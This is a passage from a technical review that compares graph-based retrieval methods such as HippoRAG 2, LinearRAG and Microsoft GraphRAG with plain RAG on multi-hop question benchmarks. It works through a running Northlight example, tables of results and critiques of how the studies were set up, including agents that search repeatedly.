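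For the Northlight question, the old version would start from the film alone. The Tell is two hops from the film and the Sorn is three, so the passage on the Tell would get more weight than the one on Orvale. HippoRAG 2 compares the whole question with the triples, so it can start closer to the answer and avoid this mistake.

### Why the generator reads the original text

Both versions of HippoRAG give the generator passages instead of triples, which limits the damage from bad extraction. *LinearRAG* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity". An extraction program may drop the "not" and store the opposite. A system that answers from triples would then repeat the error, but in HippoRAG 2 the false triple could still lead to the right passage, and the generator would receive the original sentence with the "not".

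Extraction also loses facts. In one error by the original HippoRAG, GPT-3.5 failed to extract the years the Mexican–American War began and ended, although the passage gave both. The generator can still read the dates if the search finds such a passage through its other phrases.

*PAGE-RAG* (2026) measures how much the text matters in another system that combines a graph with text retrieval. On questions about books, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 58.2% without text retrieval, but only to 87.9% without explicit paths and other hints from the graph. Removing these hints lowered accuracy more on questions for which the system normally used paths, from 94.1% to 89.7%.

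The drawback is that HippoRAG 2 doesn't produce a reasoning path. A user can check the answer against five passages, but the PageRank weights don't show which chain of facts connects them.

### LinearRAG: connections without relations

Zhuang and colleagues argue that extracting relations is expensive, error-prone and unnecessary, because the sentences already express them. Their system, LinearRAG, uses a small conventional program to find names in the text. The graph has nodes for entities, sentences and passages, and an edge shows only that a sentence or passage mentions an entity. Indexing requires no language model and took 250 seconds on the 2WikiMultiHopQA passages, compared with 1,147 for HippoRAG 2.

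The search begins with the entities named in the question and spreads to others that share a sentence with them. Each sentence passes on a score in proportion to its similarity to the question:

a\_t = max( a\_(t−1), Eᵀ( σ ⊙ E a\_(t−1) ) ).

Here, a\_t lists the entities' scores after round t, and σ lists each sentence's similarity to the question. The matrix E has a 1 wherever a sentence mentions an entity and a 0 elsewhere. The product E a\_(t−1) adds up the scores of the entities in each sentence, and ⊙ multiplies each sum by that sentence's similarity. Eᵀ then adds up, for each entity, the results from the sentences that mention it. An entity keeps its old score if that is higher.

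Suppose Northlight starts with a score of 1, and the sentence about its director has a similarity of 0.7. Ana Ruiz then gets a score of 1 × 0.7 = 0.7. If the sentence about Ruiz's birth has a similarity of 0.6, Orvale gets 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 in the next round. The program drops entities with low scores, then runs personalized PageRank on the entities and passages to rank the passages.

In Zhuang and colleagues' tests, every system used GPT-4o-mini and the same embedding model, which was smaller than NV-Embed-v2. GPT-4o-mini also judged whether the answers were correct.

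| System | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG, five passages | 29.6% | 43.0% | 58.6% |
| First HippoRAG | 24.1% | 59.9% | 59.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 35.0% | 55.0% | 64.3% |
| LinearRAG | 37.0% | 63.7% | 66.5% |

LinearRAG did best on all three tests, though it stores no named relations. In one of the paper's examples, the question is the nationality of the husband of Beatrice I, Countess of Burgundy. LinearRAG found a sentence that mentions both Beatrice and Frederick Barbarossa, and then one about Barbarossa's election as King of Germany. HippoRAG 2 answered "French", an error the researchers attribute to a missing triple for the marriage.

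These are the developers' own tests, and results for competing systems can vary a lot with the setup. LightRAG answered 28.6% of the MuSiQue questions correctly here, about the same as plain RAG. In the HippoRAG 2 paper, LightRAG's F1 on MuSiQue was 1.6, far below the generator's 26.1 without retrieval, so something probably went wrong in that test.

### More evidence, less relevance

Zhuang and colleagues also report that, on questions about medical guidelines, graph methods such as LightRAG and the first HippoRAG had moderately higher evidence recall than plain RAG but lower context relevance. The graph methods scored between 36.86% and 54.61% on relevance, while plain RAG scored 62.87%.

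The gain in recall came almost entirely from one type of question, creative writing tasks based on the guidelines. On these tasks, plain RAG found 44.9% of the evidence, LightRAG 81.3% and the first HippoRAG 81.7%. On the other three types (simple facts, complex reasoning and summaries), both graph systems were within six points of plain RAG and often below it.

The two measures come from *When to use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which defines context relevance as the similarity in meaning between the question and the retrieved text. This definition favours plain RAG, which retrieves by similarity and so ranked the passage on the Tell above the one on Orvale that was needed for the answer. A low relevance score is therefore not always a fault in multi-hop retrieval.

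But some of the retrieved text was probably useless. On the medical questions, Xiang and colleagues measured average prompts of about 950 tokens for plain RAG, 1,000 for HippoRAG 2, 7,300 for the first HippoRAG and 100,000 for LightRAG. On separate questions about novels, HippoRAG 2 scored slightly higher than plain RAG on relevance. LinearRAG had higher recall than plain RAG on all four types of medical question and higher relevance on two. So retrieval with a graph can find more evidence without filling the prompt with irrelevant text.

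### Do named relations do the work?

LinearRAG's results suggest that a system can find the right passages without named relations. Removing the relations may not be what caused the improvement, because LinearRAG also compares the question with sentences and spreads scores differently. But HippoRAG 2's design also suggests that named relations may be unnecessary for finding passages, since its PageRank step ignores relation names and most of its edges connect similar phrases.

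However, having more links doesn't guarantee better results. *EAGR* (2026) describes a system that links passages through shared descriptors and normally follows only selected ones. When the system followed every descriptor of a relevant passage, average accuracy fell 23.3 points, below that of plain RAG. *SAG* (2026) compares HippoRAG 2 with a system that links events to entities. HippoRAG 2's graph had 4.5 times as many links, but its evidence recall on MuSiQue was 65.1%, compared with 80.4% for the other system.

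The important step seems to be using the question to decide which connections to follow. HippoRAG 2 does this by comparing the question with triples, and LinearRAG by comparing it with sentences. In HippoRAG 2, the relation's name helps as part of the text that the embedding model compares with the question.

Lau, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Static Graph*, extend this selection to the graph's edges. They point out that HippoRAG 2 fixes the strength of its edges before it sees a question, so weight can drift towards well-connected but irrelevant nodes. If a question asks which university Marie Curie's doctoral advisor attended, too much weight may flow to "Radioactivity" and too little to the advisor, Gabriel Lippmann. For each question, their version has a language model rate the edges leaving the starting nodes, then strengthens or weakens those edges based on the ratings.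 They report modest gains in evidence recall and larger gains in the share of questions for which the system finds all the evidence.

Systems such as Think-on-Graph still need named relations because the triples themselves are the evidence. If a generator received only the facts that Northlight is connected to Brask and Brask to the Tell, it couldn't determine whether Brask was the director's birthplace or a filming location. In HippoRAG 2 and LinearRAG, the generator can get that information from the passages.

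## Graph and plain retrieval compared under the same conditions

Most comparisons so far come from developers testing their own systems. Han and colleagues, who developed none of the systems they tested, compared plain RAG with several graph methods under the same settings. They cut all documents into passages of about 256 tokens, used the same OpenAI embedding model for every similarity search, and had each method retrieve ten items per question. They used GPT-4o-mini to extract the graphs and Llama-3.1-8B or Llama-3.1-70B to generate the answers.

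Besides plain RAG, HippoRAG 2 and Microsoft GraphRAG, they tested a simpler method that finds the question's entities in an extracted graph and collects the triples around them. One version gives the generator only the triples, and the other adds the text they came from. They also included RAPTOR, which groups similar passages, summarizes each group, and then groups and summarizes the summaries. RAPTOR has no entities or relations, so it helps to show whether a gain requires a knowledge graph. These are the results with the 8B generator:

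| Method | Natural Questions, F1 | HotpotQA, F1 | MultiHop-RAG, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 64.78 | 60.04 | 67.02% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 61.03 | 63.01 | 70.27% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local search | 63.01 | 61.66 | 69.01% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, global search | 54.48 | 45.16 | 64.40% |
| RAPTOR | 60.04 | 61.31 | 68.78% |
| Triples and their source text | 50.27 | 42.60 | 48.51% |
| Triples only | 34.28 | 25.02 | 41.24% |

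Plain RAG did best on the simple questions in Natural Questions, and HippoRAG 2 did best on the two multi-hop tests. But the two differed by only three or four points, and RAPTOR, which doesn't use a knowledge graph, got about half of HippoRAG 2's gain on the multi-hop tests. On the multi-hop questions in NovelQA, a set of questions about novels, plain RAG and HippoRAG 2 scored nearly the same, at 47.3% and 47.8%.

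### Questions that the documents can't answer

MultiHop-RAG has four types of question. Inference questions ask for an entity that several articles describe, comparison questions ask how reports relate to each other, and temporal questions ask about the order of events. Questions of the fourth type have no answer in the articles, so the system should reply that it has insufficient information.

| Method | Inference | Comparison | Temporal | Unanswerable |
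|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 92.16% | 57.59% | 30.70% | 96.01% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 91.54% | 58.41% | 49.91% | 85.71% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local search | 86.89% | 60.63% | 50.60% | 80.07% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, global search | 89.34% | 64.02% | 53.34% | 19.27% |
| Triples only | 55.76% | 22.55% | 18.70% | 98.67% |

HippoRAG 2's overall lead comes almost entirely from the temporal questions. It did clearly worse than plain RAG on the 301 unanswerable questions, answering 43 that it should have declined, compared with 12 for plain RAG. Global search answered 243. It gives the generator summaries of broad topics, which probably contain something that looks relevant to almost any question about the news.

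The graph methods may have scored higher on temporal questions partly because they declined to answer less often, which would also explain their mistakes on unanswerable questions. Many temporal questions have only two possible answers, such as "before" and "after", so guessing would be right about half the time. Plain RAG scored well below that, at 30.70%, which suggests that it often declined to answer. The paper doesn't report how often each method declined, so this explanation is a guess.

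A system that never answered anything would score 100% on unanswerable questions, so a high score on them doesn't by itself show that a system is reliable. Triples alone scored close to 100% on these questions but did badly on every other type.

### Why triples alone did so badly

The method that uses only triples lost information during both extraction and search. On HotpotQA, the extracted graph contained only about 65.8% of the answer entities, and the search then missed many of those. The retrieved triples contained the text of the answer for 39.2% of the questions, while plain RAG's passages contained it for 88.6%. Adding the source text to the triples raised the triples' 39.2% to 69.8%.

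### Longer prompts and better graphs

Retrieving ten items per question with each method makes the comparison uneven, because the items differ in length. A plain RAG item is a passage, while a local search item is an entity with its description, relationships and community summaries. As a result, plain RAG retrieved an average of 3,631 tokens on MultiHop-RAG, and local search retrieved 9,770.

Han and colleagues repeated the test, giving plain RAG enough passages to roughly match local search's token count. With the 70B generator, plain RAG's accuracy rose from 65.77% to 71.01%, almost equal to local search's 71.17%. On temporal questions, it rose from 25.73% to 43.74%, closing about three-quarters of the gap with local search. Most of local search's apparent advantage therefore came from giving the generator more text. Text length is unlikely to explain HippoRAG 2's results, because HippoRAG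 2 also retrieves passages.

A better graph improved accuracy only with the larger generator. When GPT-4o extracted the graph instead of GPT-4o-mini, the accuracy of local search rose from 71.17% to 75.08% with the 70B generator, four points above plain RAG with the longer prompt. With the 8B generator, it fell slightly, from 69.01% to 68.74%. Both generators also became worse at recognizing unanswerable questions. The 70B model's score on them fell from 88.70% to 81.06%, and the 8B model's from 80.07% to 70.43%. A more complete graph seems to give the generator more material for unsupported answers.

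The researchers also tried reranking, in which a second model reads the question together with each of 20 retrieved candidates and keeps the best ten. Reranking generally improved all methods, especially on MultiHop-RAG, but plain RAG still did better on Natural Questions, and the graph methods still usually did better on MultiHop-RAG.

The gains can be expensive. On LongBench-v2, a test with very long documents, HippoRAG 2 scored 40.3% on questions that draw on several documents, compared with 35.1% for plain RAG. On questions about a single document, it scored 33.8%, below plain RAG's 37.5%. Including indexing, HippoRAG 2 used 220.6 million tokens and plain RAG used 32.9 million. Nearly all of plain RAG's tokens were for embeddings, which cost much less than calls to a language model.

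### Choosing a method for each question

Plain RAG and local search often succeed on different questions. With the 8B generator on MultiHop-RAG, local search was right and plain RAG wrong on 13.6% of the questions, and the reverse was true on another 11.6%. A system that always chose the right method for each question would therefore reach about 81% accuracy, compared with 67% for plain RAG and 69% for local search.

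Han and colleagues tried two ways to get some of this benefit. In the first, a language model classified each question, sending those that asked for a simple fact to plain RAG and those that required reasoning to local search. In the second, the generator received the results of both searches. With the 70B generator, routing beat the best single method by 1.1%, and combining the results beat it by 6.4%. But combining requires two searches for every question, and some of its benefit may again come from the longer prompt.

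Routing by question type worked poorly when Guo, Su and colleagues (2026), in *R2Adapter*, tried it with HippoRAG 2. They used Llama-3.3-70B as the generator and the strong embedding model NV-Embed-v2. Averaged over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, the F1 scores were:

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Always plain RAG | 60.7 |
| Language model chooses, as in Han and colleagues' test | 61.7 |
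| Trained router chooses | 65.7 |
| Always HippoRAG 2 | 65.8 |
| Trained router, with some questions rewritten | 66.9 |

To train their router, a small classifier, Guo and colleagues ran HippoRAG 2 and plain RAG on 14,969 difficult HotpotQA questions. Both systems found all the needed documents for 14,274 questions, HippoRAG 2 alone did so for 662, and plain RAG alone for 33. The set includes no questions on which both failed, so the researchers probably left those out. On these questions, the graph was rarely necessary for finding the evidence, but it almost never made the search worse.

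This explains why routing didn't improve accuracy over always using the graph. It did save computation, because the router skipped the graph search for up to 59% of the questions. The small gain in the last row came from rewriting. When the router chose the graph with low confidence, a language model added to the question a list of the facts needed, with blanks for the unknown entities. For Northlight, the list might be directedBy(Northlight, director), bornIn(director, town) and liesOn(town, ?). This list should be easier to match with the triples in HippoRAG 2's graph.

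### From simple facts to creative writing

Xiang and colleagues built GraphRAG-Bench to test whether graphs help more as tasks become harder. Its tasks have four levels of difficulty, from retrieving a fact to writing something new based on the documents, such as a newspaper report of a scene in a novel. The documents are cancer treatment guidelines and little-known novels from before the 20th century. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers. Three-quarters of the accuracy score depends on whether the answer's statements agree with the reference answer, and one-quarter on how similar the two answers are in meaning.

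| Task | Novels, plain RAG | Novels, HippoRAG 2 | Medical, plain RAG | Medical, HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact retrieval | 60.92 | 60.14 | 64.73 | 66.28 |
| Complex reasoning | 42.93 | 53.38 | 58.64 | 61.98 |
| Summarizing | 51.30 | 64.10 | 65.75 | 63.08 |
| Creative writing | 38.26 | 48.28 | 60.61 | 68.05 |

Plain RAG had a reranker in this comparison. HippoRAG 2 and plain RAG had similar scores on simple facts, but HippoRAG 2 was more than ten points ahead on all three harder tasks about the novels. Its advantage was less consistent on the medical guidelines, where it did worse than plain RAG at summarizing. Microsoft GraphRAG's local search scored lower than plain RAG on all four medical tasks, with only 38.63 on fact retrieval.

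A more accurate system sometimes gave less complete answers. Xiang and colleagues also measured how much of the relevant evidence the summaries covered. Plain RAG's summaries covered 83.64% on the novels and 78.54% on the medical guidelines, while HippoRAG 2's covered 70.84% and 46.13%. A user who needs every relevant treatment option might therefore prefer plain RAG.

The questions may also favour graph systems. The researchers had GPT-4.1 extract a graph from the documents, then generated questions from chains and groups of facts in that graph. Real users' questions might not follow such connections.

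The paper also claims that plain RAG gets much worse as the collection grows, while HippoRAG 2 remains stable. But plain RAG's scores for the smallest collection are probably a copying error, because all four are identical to its scores on the medical guidelines. On complex reasoning about the novels, its reported accuracy falls from 58.64 with the smallest collection to 43.20 with the largest. The paper's main results give 42.93 for plain RAG on this task, and if that figure replaces 58.64, there is no decline.

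### Which parts of a graph system matter

Microsoft GraphRAG may do badly on specific questions because of its usual design. In *Dissecting GraphRAG*, Nishida, Munne and colleagues (2026) changed one part of such a system at a time. They wrote questions about biomedical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, such as "What chemical compounds induce the diseases that are also induced by Clonazepam?" Each question had at least two correct answers. GPT-4o answered from ten retrieved pieces of text of up to 100 tokens each.

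With the usual design, the graph system did slightly worse than plain RAG. The researchers then tried three changes:

- **Better triples.** They replaced the triples that GPT-4o-mini had extracted with ones that people had annotated.
- **Smaller groups.** Instead of dividing the graph into communities, they made one group for each entity and its immediate neighbours.
- **Complete lists.** Instead of having a model summarize each group, a program listed all its entities and triples in a fixed format.

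The table shows the share of correct answers that each version found.

| Version | Biomedical abstracts | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted triples, communities, model-written summaries | 4.8% | 14.5% |
| Annotated triples, communities, model-written summaries | 11.7% | 18.3% |
| Annotated triples, smaller groups, model-written summaries | 33.5% | 26.5% |
| Annotated triples, smaller groups, complete lists | 56.7% | 26.7% |
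| Extracted triples, smaller groups, complete lists | 28.0% | 21.1% |

The best version was far better than the usual design, but it needed human annotation. One passage in the paper attributes its scores to an automatic extractor, but the results tables show they came from annotated triples. Extraction was a serious weakness. On the Wikipedia articles, only 10.8% of the relations that GPT-4o-mini extracted matched the annotations, though some of the others may have been true facts that the annotators had not recorded.

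Model-written summaries left out facts and sometimes added false ones. The lists were also much faster to produce. For the biomedical communities, a program generated them in 0.3 seconds, while the model took 46 minutes to write the summaries.

These questions suit a graph unusually well. The researchers generated them from the annotated triples, and the multi-hop questions about the biomedical abstracts average almost 40 correct answers each. A list of triples can fit many of those answers into 100 tokens, which an ordinary passage usually can't. The score also measures only recall, so adding wrong answers doesn't lower it.

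Nishida and colleagues also combined graph and text but kept the total at ten retrieved pieces. Searching both sources together gave about the same result as searching the graph alone, and taking five pieces from each did worse. This supports the suspicion that Han and colleagues' larger gain from combining methods came partly from the additional text.

### Finding the evidence or explaining it

A graph might help by finding passages that a similarity search misses, or by making the facts in retrieved passages easier for the generator to use. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* tests these two effects separately, using the same extracted graph. The baseline retrieves three short passages. One version adds up to eight triples from the documents already retrieved. The other uses the graph to find up to two more passages linked to entities in the question, without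 adding triples.

The table shows HotpotQA results averaged over four generators (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick). "Complete evidence" is the share of questions for which the system retrieved both needed articles.

| Questions | Version | Complete evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Baseline | 22% | 48.5% |
| Bridge | Triples added | 22% | 50.5% |
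| Bridge | Passages added | 46% | 65.5% |
| Comparison | Baseline | 86% | 92.0% |
| Comparison | Triples added | 86% | 91.0% |
| Comparison | Passages added | 98% | 93.0% |

Adding triples made little difference, but adding passages improved accuracy on bridge questions by 17 points. Each of the four generators gained between 12 and 22 points. Triples from passages already retrieved can't supply a fact missing from those passages, such as the one about the Sorn in the Northlight example.

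When the baseline retrieved both articles for a bridge question, the generators answered correctly 97.7% of the time, which left little room to improve how they used the evidence. They were also right 34.6% of the time when at least one article was missing, probably because they had learned the facts in training or could guess from partial evidence. On scientific pages that the generators were less likely to have memorized, they never answered a multi-hop question correctly without all the evidence.

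The experiment doesn't include a version of plain RAG that retrieves five passages instead of three, so some of the 17-point gain could come from reading more text. The researchers argue against this because extra passages hardly helped on comparison questions, but accuracy on those was already 92%, which left little room for improvement. The experiment also used only 50 questions of each type.

### Why the studies disagree

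The type of question explains part of the disagreement. Comparison questions in HotpotQA, unlike bridge questions, name both things to look up, so an ordinary search can usually find both articles. A test with many simple or comparison questions will therefore show little benefit from a graph, even if the graph helps with other questions.

The strength of the plain RAG system used for comparison matters at least as much. In Guo and colleagues' results, plain RAG's average F1 on the three multi-hop tests was 45.2 with an older embedding model, Contriever, and 60.7 with NV-Embed-v2, a gain of 15.5 points. HippoRAG 2, which also used NV-Embed-v2, added another 5.1. Microsoft GraphRAG scored 54.0, which is better than plain RAG with Contriever but worse than plain RAG with NV-Embed-v2. Nishida and colleagues used Contriever, which may have made their graph system's advantage larger.

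Differences in set-up can produce even more extreme results. In *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026), graph retrieval beat a single embedding search by an average of 27 points on multi-hop questions, compared with HippoRAG 2's lead of about 3 points on HotpotQA in Han and colleagues' test. In *UnWeaving the knots of GraphRAG* (2026), Microsoft GraphRAG came last, and its answers were less factually correct than those of a model without any retrieval.

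Even answer length can change the ranking, because F1 penalizes extra words. HippoRAG 2's standard prompt specifies short answers. When *RAGU* (2026) required short answers from every system, HippoRAG 2's lead shrank on most tests but remained on the hardest multi-hop questions.

The generator also affects the size of the benefit. Xiang and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on the medical guidelines, using the same graph each time. HippoRAG 2's average lead over plain RAG was about one point with the 3B model and almost five points with the 7B and 14B models. In Han and colleagues' tests, the better graph helped the 70B generator but not the 8B one. Very small models may not be able to use the additional evidence. GPT-4o's smaller gain from Think-on-Graph 2.0 on Wikipedia questions suggests that the evidence also helps less when a model has already learned the facts.

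## Whether a graph still helps when the model can search repeatedly

With a single search, plain RAG missed a passage needed for the Northlight question. A model that can search repeatedly can look up one fact at a time:

| Search | Passage found | Next clue |
|---|---|---|
| "Who directed the film Northlight?" | "Northlight is a drama film directed by Ana Ruiz." | Ana Ruiz |
| "Where was Ana Ruiz born?" | "Ana Ruiz, born in Orvale, trained as an actor." | Orvale |
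| "Which river does Orvale lie on?" | "Orvale, a market town known for its glassworks, lies on the Sorn." | The Sorn |

The third search includes the name Orvale, so a similarity search can easily find the missing passage. The model has built the chain itself, without anyone having to extract a graph. If this works reliably, the main argument for graphs on multi-hop questions becomes much weaker.

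A model that searches repeatedly has to identify which fact is missing, and a mistake in the first search, such as finding a novel called Northlight, can mislead the later ones. Each search also requires another call to the model, which usually rereads everything found so far. A graph might still help by retrieving several links at once.

An agent is a model that decides when and what to search. Think-on-Graph's agent searches a curated graph, but the agents in this section mostly search documents.

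### The same agents with and without a graph

*Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* introduces RAGSearch, a benchmark that changes the search tool while keeping the language model and the style of agent the same. The tool uses plain RAG or one of five other methods: Microsoft GraphRAG, HippoRAG 2, LinearRAG, HyperGraphRAG (whose edges can join more than two entities) and RAPTOR, the tree of summaries that has no knowledge graph. The questions come from the full test or development sets of six datasets: Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, which mostly ask for single facts, and HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

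The researchers tested prompted and trained agents:

- **Search-o1** lets the model search whenever it lacks a fact, and condenses the results before the model continues.
- **GraphSearch** splits the question into smaller ones, searches for each and checks whether the evidence is sufficient. Despite its name, it also works with plain RAG.
- **Search-R1 and Graph-R1** learn to search through reinforcement learning, on a sample of 5,000 questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Search-R1 uses plain RAG and Graph-R1 uses a graph. Both can search up to five times.

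The table shows average accuracy on the three multi-hop tests with Qwen2.5-7B. An answer counts as correct if it contains the official answer. The graph column uses whichever of the five methods did best on each test, which slightly favours graphs.

| Agent | Plain RAG | Best graph method | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one search) | 25.2% | 52.4% | 27.2 |
| Search-o1 | 25.3% | 46.9% | 21.6 |
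| GraphSearch | 33.0% | 64.6% | 31.6 |
| Trained agents | 27.9% | 53.5% | 25.6 |

The researchers conclude that repeated search narrows the gap between plain RAG and graph methods, but the gap widened with GraphSearch. Results also differed between tests. On HotpotQA, repeated search raised plain RAG's accuracy from 19.0% to between 33.8% and 38.2%, and the gap shrank with every agent. On MuSiQue, where searching step by step should help most, plain RAG's accuracy fell from 21.0% to between 12.6% and 14.4%. On single-fact questions, graph methods led by an average of less than one point with one search and 2.4 points with agents.

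Repeated search looks better on HotpotQA when measured by F1. The gap was 13.6 points with one search, 2.5 with Search-o1 and 6.1 with the trained agents. But on MuSiQue, it grew from 12.1 points with one search to more than 19 with the trained agents.

### A smaller collection for the graphs

The comparison is seriously flawed because plain RAG searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, while the researchers built the graphs from the passages supplied with each question. HotpotQA supplies ten paragraphs per question, including the two needed for the answer. The graph methods therefore seem to have searched a far smaller collection that was certain to contain the evidence. This could explain why their lead with one search was so much larger than in studies that gave both methods the same documents.

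RAPTOR's results support this suspicion. RAPTOR uses no entities or relations, yet with GraphSearch it averaged 55.5% on the multi-hop tests, over 22 points more than plain RAG. Microsoft GraphRAG and LinearRAG both averaged about 54%. Something other than a knowledge graph must therefore account for most of the gap in that experiment.

Comparisons among the five methods are fairer because all five used the supplied passages. HippoRAG 2 beat RAPTOR by nine points with GraphSearch and by 17 with Search-o1. These results are better evidence that a graph can still help an agent, although they don't show how plain RAG would have done on the same passages.

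### Larger models, stability and cost

A better model should plan its own searches better, so a graph should help it less. When the researchers replaced Qwen2.5-7B with the 32B version in Search-o1, the graph methods' lead fell from 9.0 to 6.2 points on HotpotQA but rose from 19.8 to 23.4 on MuSiQue. Among the trained agents, the average lead on four tests fell from 14.7 points with 3B models to 9.8 with 7B models. These models are all small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the trend isn't consistent enough to extend to current ones.

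Agents also gave steadier results with HippoRAG 2. On HotpotQA, Search-o1's accuracy varied by about ±0.2 points with HippoRAG 2 and ±1.0 with plain RAG, and the trained agents showed a similar difference. Even the larger variation is small compared with the gaps in accuracy.

The agents searched only about twice per HotpotQA question with either method. With Search-o1, recall was 79% for plain RAG and 80% for HippoRAG 2, but accuracy differed by nine points, so finding more documents can't fully explain the gap. In one example, the agent stopped searching too early but still happened to answer correctly. Asked whether the Laleli Mosque and Esma Sultan Mansion are in the same neighbourhood, Search-o1 looked up only the mosque and answered "No".

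The graph methods need preparation before the first question. The researchers measured the following costs per million tokens of text, using GPT-4o-mini where a method needs a language model:

| Method | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| LinearRAG | 0.68 | $0 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 1.19 | $2.85 |
| HyperGraphRAG | 1.37 | $3.93 |
| RAPTOR | 1.70 | $6.38 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | 1.72 | $13.19 |

An organization that asks many questions about a stable collection can spread the work of building a graph over all of them. Repeated search needs little preparation but more work for each question.

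### Nine ways to search the same medical data

Chen, Razkenari and colleagues (2026), in *Is GraphRAG Needed?*, tested repeated search on STaRK-Prime, a dataset that comes with a curated graph. The graph has about 129,000 biomedical entities, such as drugs, genes and diseases, each with a text description, and 8.1 million relations between them. The researchers, from Amazon Web Services and Cisco, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet questions written by people and had it return a ranked list of entities.

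They scored the lists by mean reciprocal rank. A question's score is 1 if the first entity is correct, 1/2 if the first correct one is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores over all questions.

| Set-up | Correct entity first | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| One search of the descriptions | 61.5% | 0.677 |
| One search, with each entity's relations added to its description | 69.7% | 0.753 |
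| Curated graph only | 13.8% | 0.154 |
| Descriptions and an extracted graph | 56.0% | 0.616 |
| Descriptions and the curated graph | 64.2% | 0.701 |
| Fixed sequence: rewrite the question, search, rerank | 62.4% | 0.703 |
| Agent that can rewrite, search and rerank | 65.1% | 0.723 |
| Agent with document search only | 68.8% | 0.755 |
| Agent with document search and the curated graph | 60.6% | 0.683 |

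The agent did worse when it could also search the graph, and it used almost twice as many tokens (466,000 per question instead of 237,000). But the scores are consistent with a test of only about 109 questions, in which case the difference in first-place answers is nine questions.

The graph tool also repeated entity names in every triple, and overlapping results accumulated in the agent's prompt. When Chen and colleagues grouped the relations, removed duplicates and let the tool return more paths, the agent with the graph scored 0.732. A similar clean-up lowered the document-only agent's score to 0.722. The graph therefore didn't clearly help or hurt after the clean-up.

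The second row of the table is the most useful result for anyone who already has a graph. Writing each entity's immediate relations into its description and then searching once did as well as the best agent, so the system could benefit from the relations without searching the graph. This method might do worse on longer chains because it covers only one hop.

### Evidence that the model finds but doesn't use

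More searching can fill the prompt with material that the model does not use. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, an agent sent several queries at once and skipped documents it had already seen. It retrieved 94.4% of the correct entities, compared with 83.8% for the original document-only agent, but it put a correct entity first on 54.1% of questions, compared with 68.8% for the original.

Position in the prompt seems to matter. In a version that combined documents with a large part of the graph, the model named 85.5% of the correct entities that appeared in the first tenth of the prompt, compared with 26.3% of those between 30% and 40% of the way through. The most relevant documents came first, so relevance may explain some of this difference.

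Some answers are counted as missed because of how the test is designed. One question asks for "an investigational adrenergic alpha-1 receptor antagonist" studied for high blood pressure. The prompt contained all 14 correct drugs and the model named one, which is reasonable because the question is worded in the singular.

*The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (Zarrinkia, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Victoria, measured the same problem on multi-hop questions. It used KET-RAG, the cheaper graph system mentioned earlier, on 500 questions each from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The retrieved text contained the correct answer for 77% to 91% of the questions, depending on the dataset, but Llama-3.1-8B answered only 23% to 67% correctly and Llama-3.3-70B 35% to 78%. In 73% to 84% of the errors, the correct answer was in the retrieved text.

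Zarrinkia classifies all of these as reasoning failures, which probably overstates the problem. The prompt could contain the word "Sorn" in a passage about fishing but lack the facts that connect the river to Ana Ruiz. The prompts were also long, about 10,000 tokens. With much shorter prompts, the newer models in the HotpotQA experiment described earlier rarely failed on bridge questions when they had both of the articles they needed.

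Still, better use of the evidence raised accuracy without any new search. Zarrinkia had the model first rewrite the question as triples with blanks, then fill in the blanks from the retrieved text. For Northlight, the triples would be directedBy(Northlight, ?person), bornIn(?person, ?town) and liesOn(?town, ?river). This improved accuracy by 2 to 14 points. A program also shortened the prompt to about 4,000 tokens by keeping only what it could reach through the graph from the entities in the question. Together with the new prompt, this added another six points on average for the smaller models.

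With both changes and a step that chose a prompt to suit each question, the 8B model matched or beat the 70B model without these aids on all three tests, at about a twelfth of the cost. But with LightRAG, shortening the prompt lowered accuracy by 6.6 to 11 points. The graph's layout can evidently help a model organize evidence, but the benefit depends on how the system retrieves that evidence.

### What "80% more truthful" means

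Wedge, Stutter and colleagues tested repeated search with a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, in *Reducing Hallucinations in Complex Question Answering using Simple Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, presented at a workshop of the database conference VLDB 2026. None of the four studies in this section reports results with GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4, so it remains unclear how much a graph helps the strongest models of late 2026.

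The questions came from MoNaCo, a set of 1,315 human-written questions that often require information from dozens of Wikipedia articles. One asks for every battle between the Dutch and English in three wars and the victor of each. The researchers used a random sample of 510 questions and ran each system three times. They told the agents to answer "unknown" if they couldn't find the necessary information.

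Both agents could search repeatedly. The plain RAG agent had only a calculator and a tool for searching short pieces of text. The other agent could also search article titles, list an article's sections, read selected sections and follow links between articles. These tools use a graph of Wikipedia's structure, with nodes for articles, sections and paragraphs. The graph contains no triples such as bornIn(Ana Ruiz, Orvale).

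A language model, Llama 4 Maverick, graded the answers. The counts below are medians of the three runs.

| Result | Plain RAG | With graph tools | No retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 58 | 142 | 174 |
| Wrong or incomplete | 84 | 191 | 301 |
| Declined to answer | 363 | 177 | 35 |

With graph tools, the agent gave 37% fewer wrong or incomplete answers than the model without retrieval, but more than twice as many as plain RAG. Its answers contained a false claim on 26% of questions, compared with 10% for plain RAG and 42% without retrieval. These results don't support the abstract's claim that graph tools can halve the number of hallucinated answers. The number of questions that the agent declined to answer did roughly halve.

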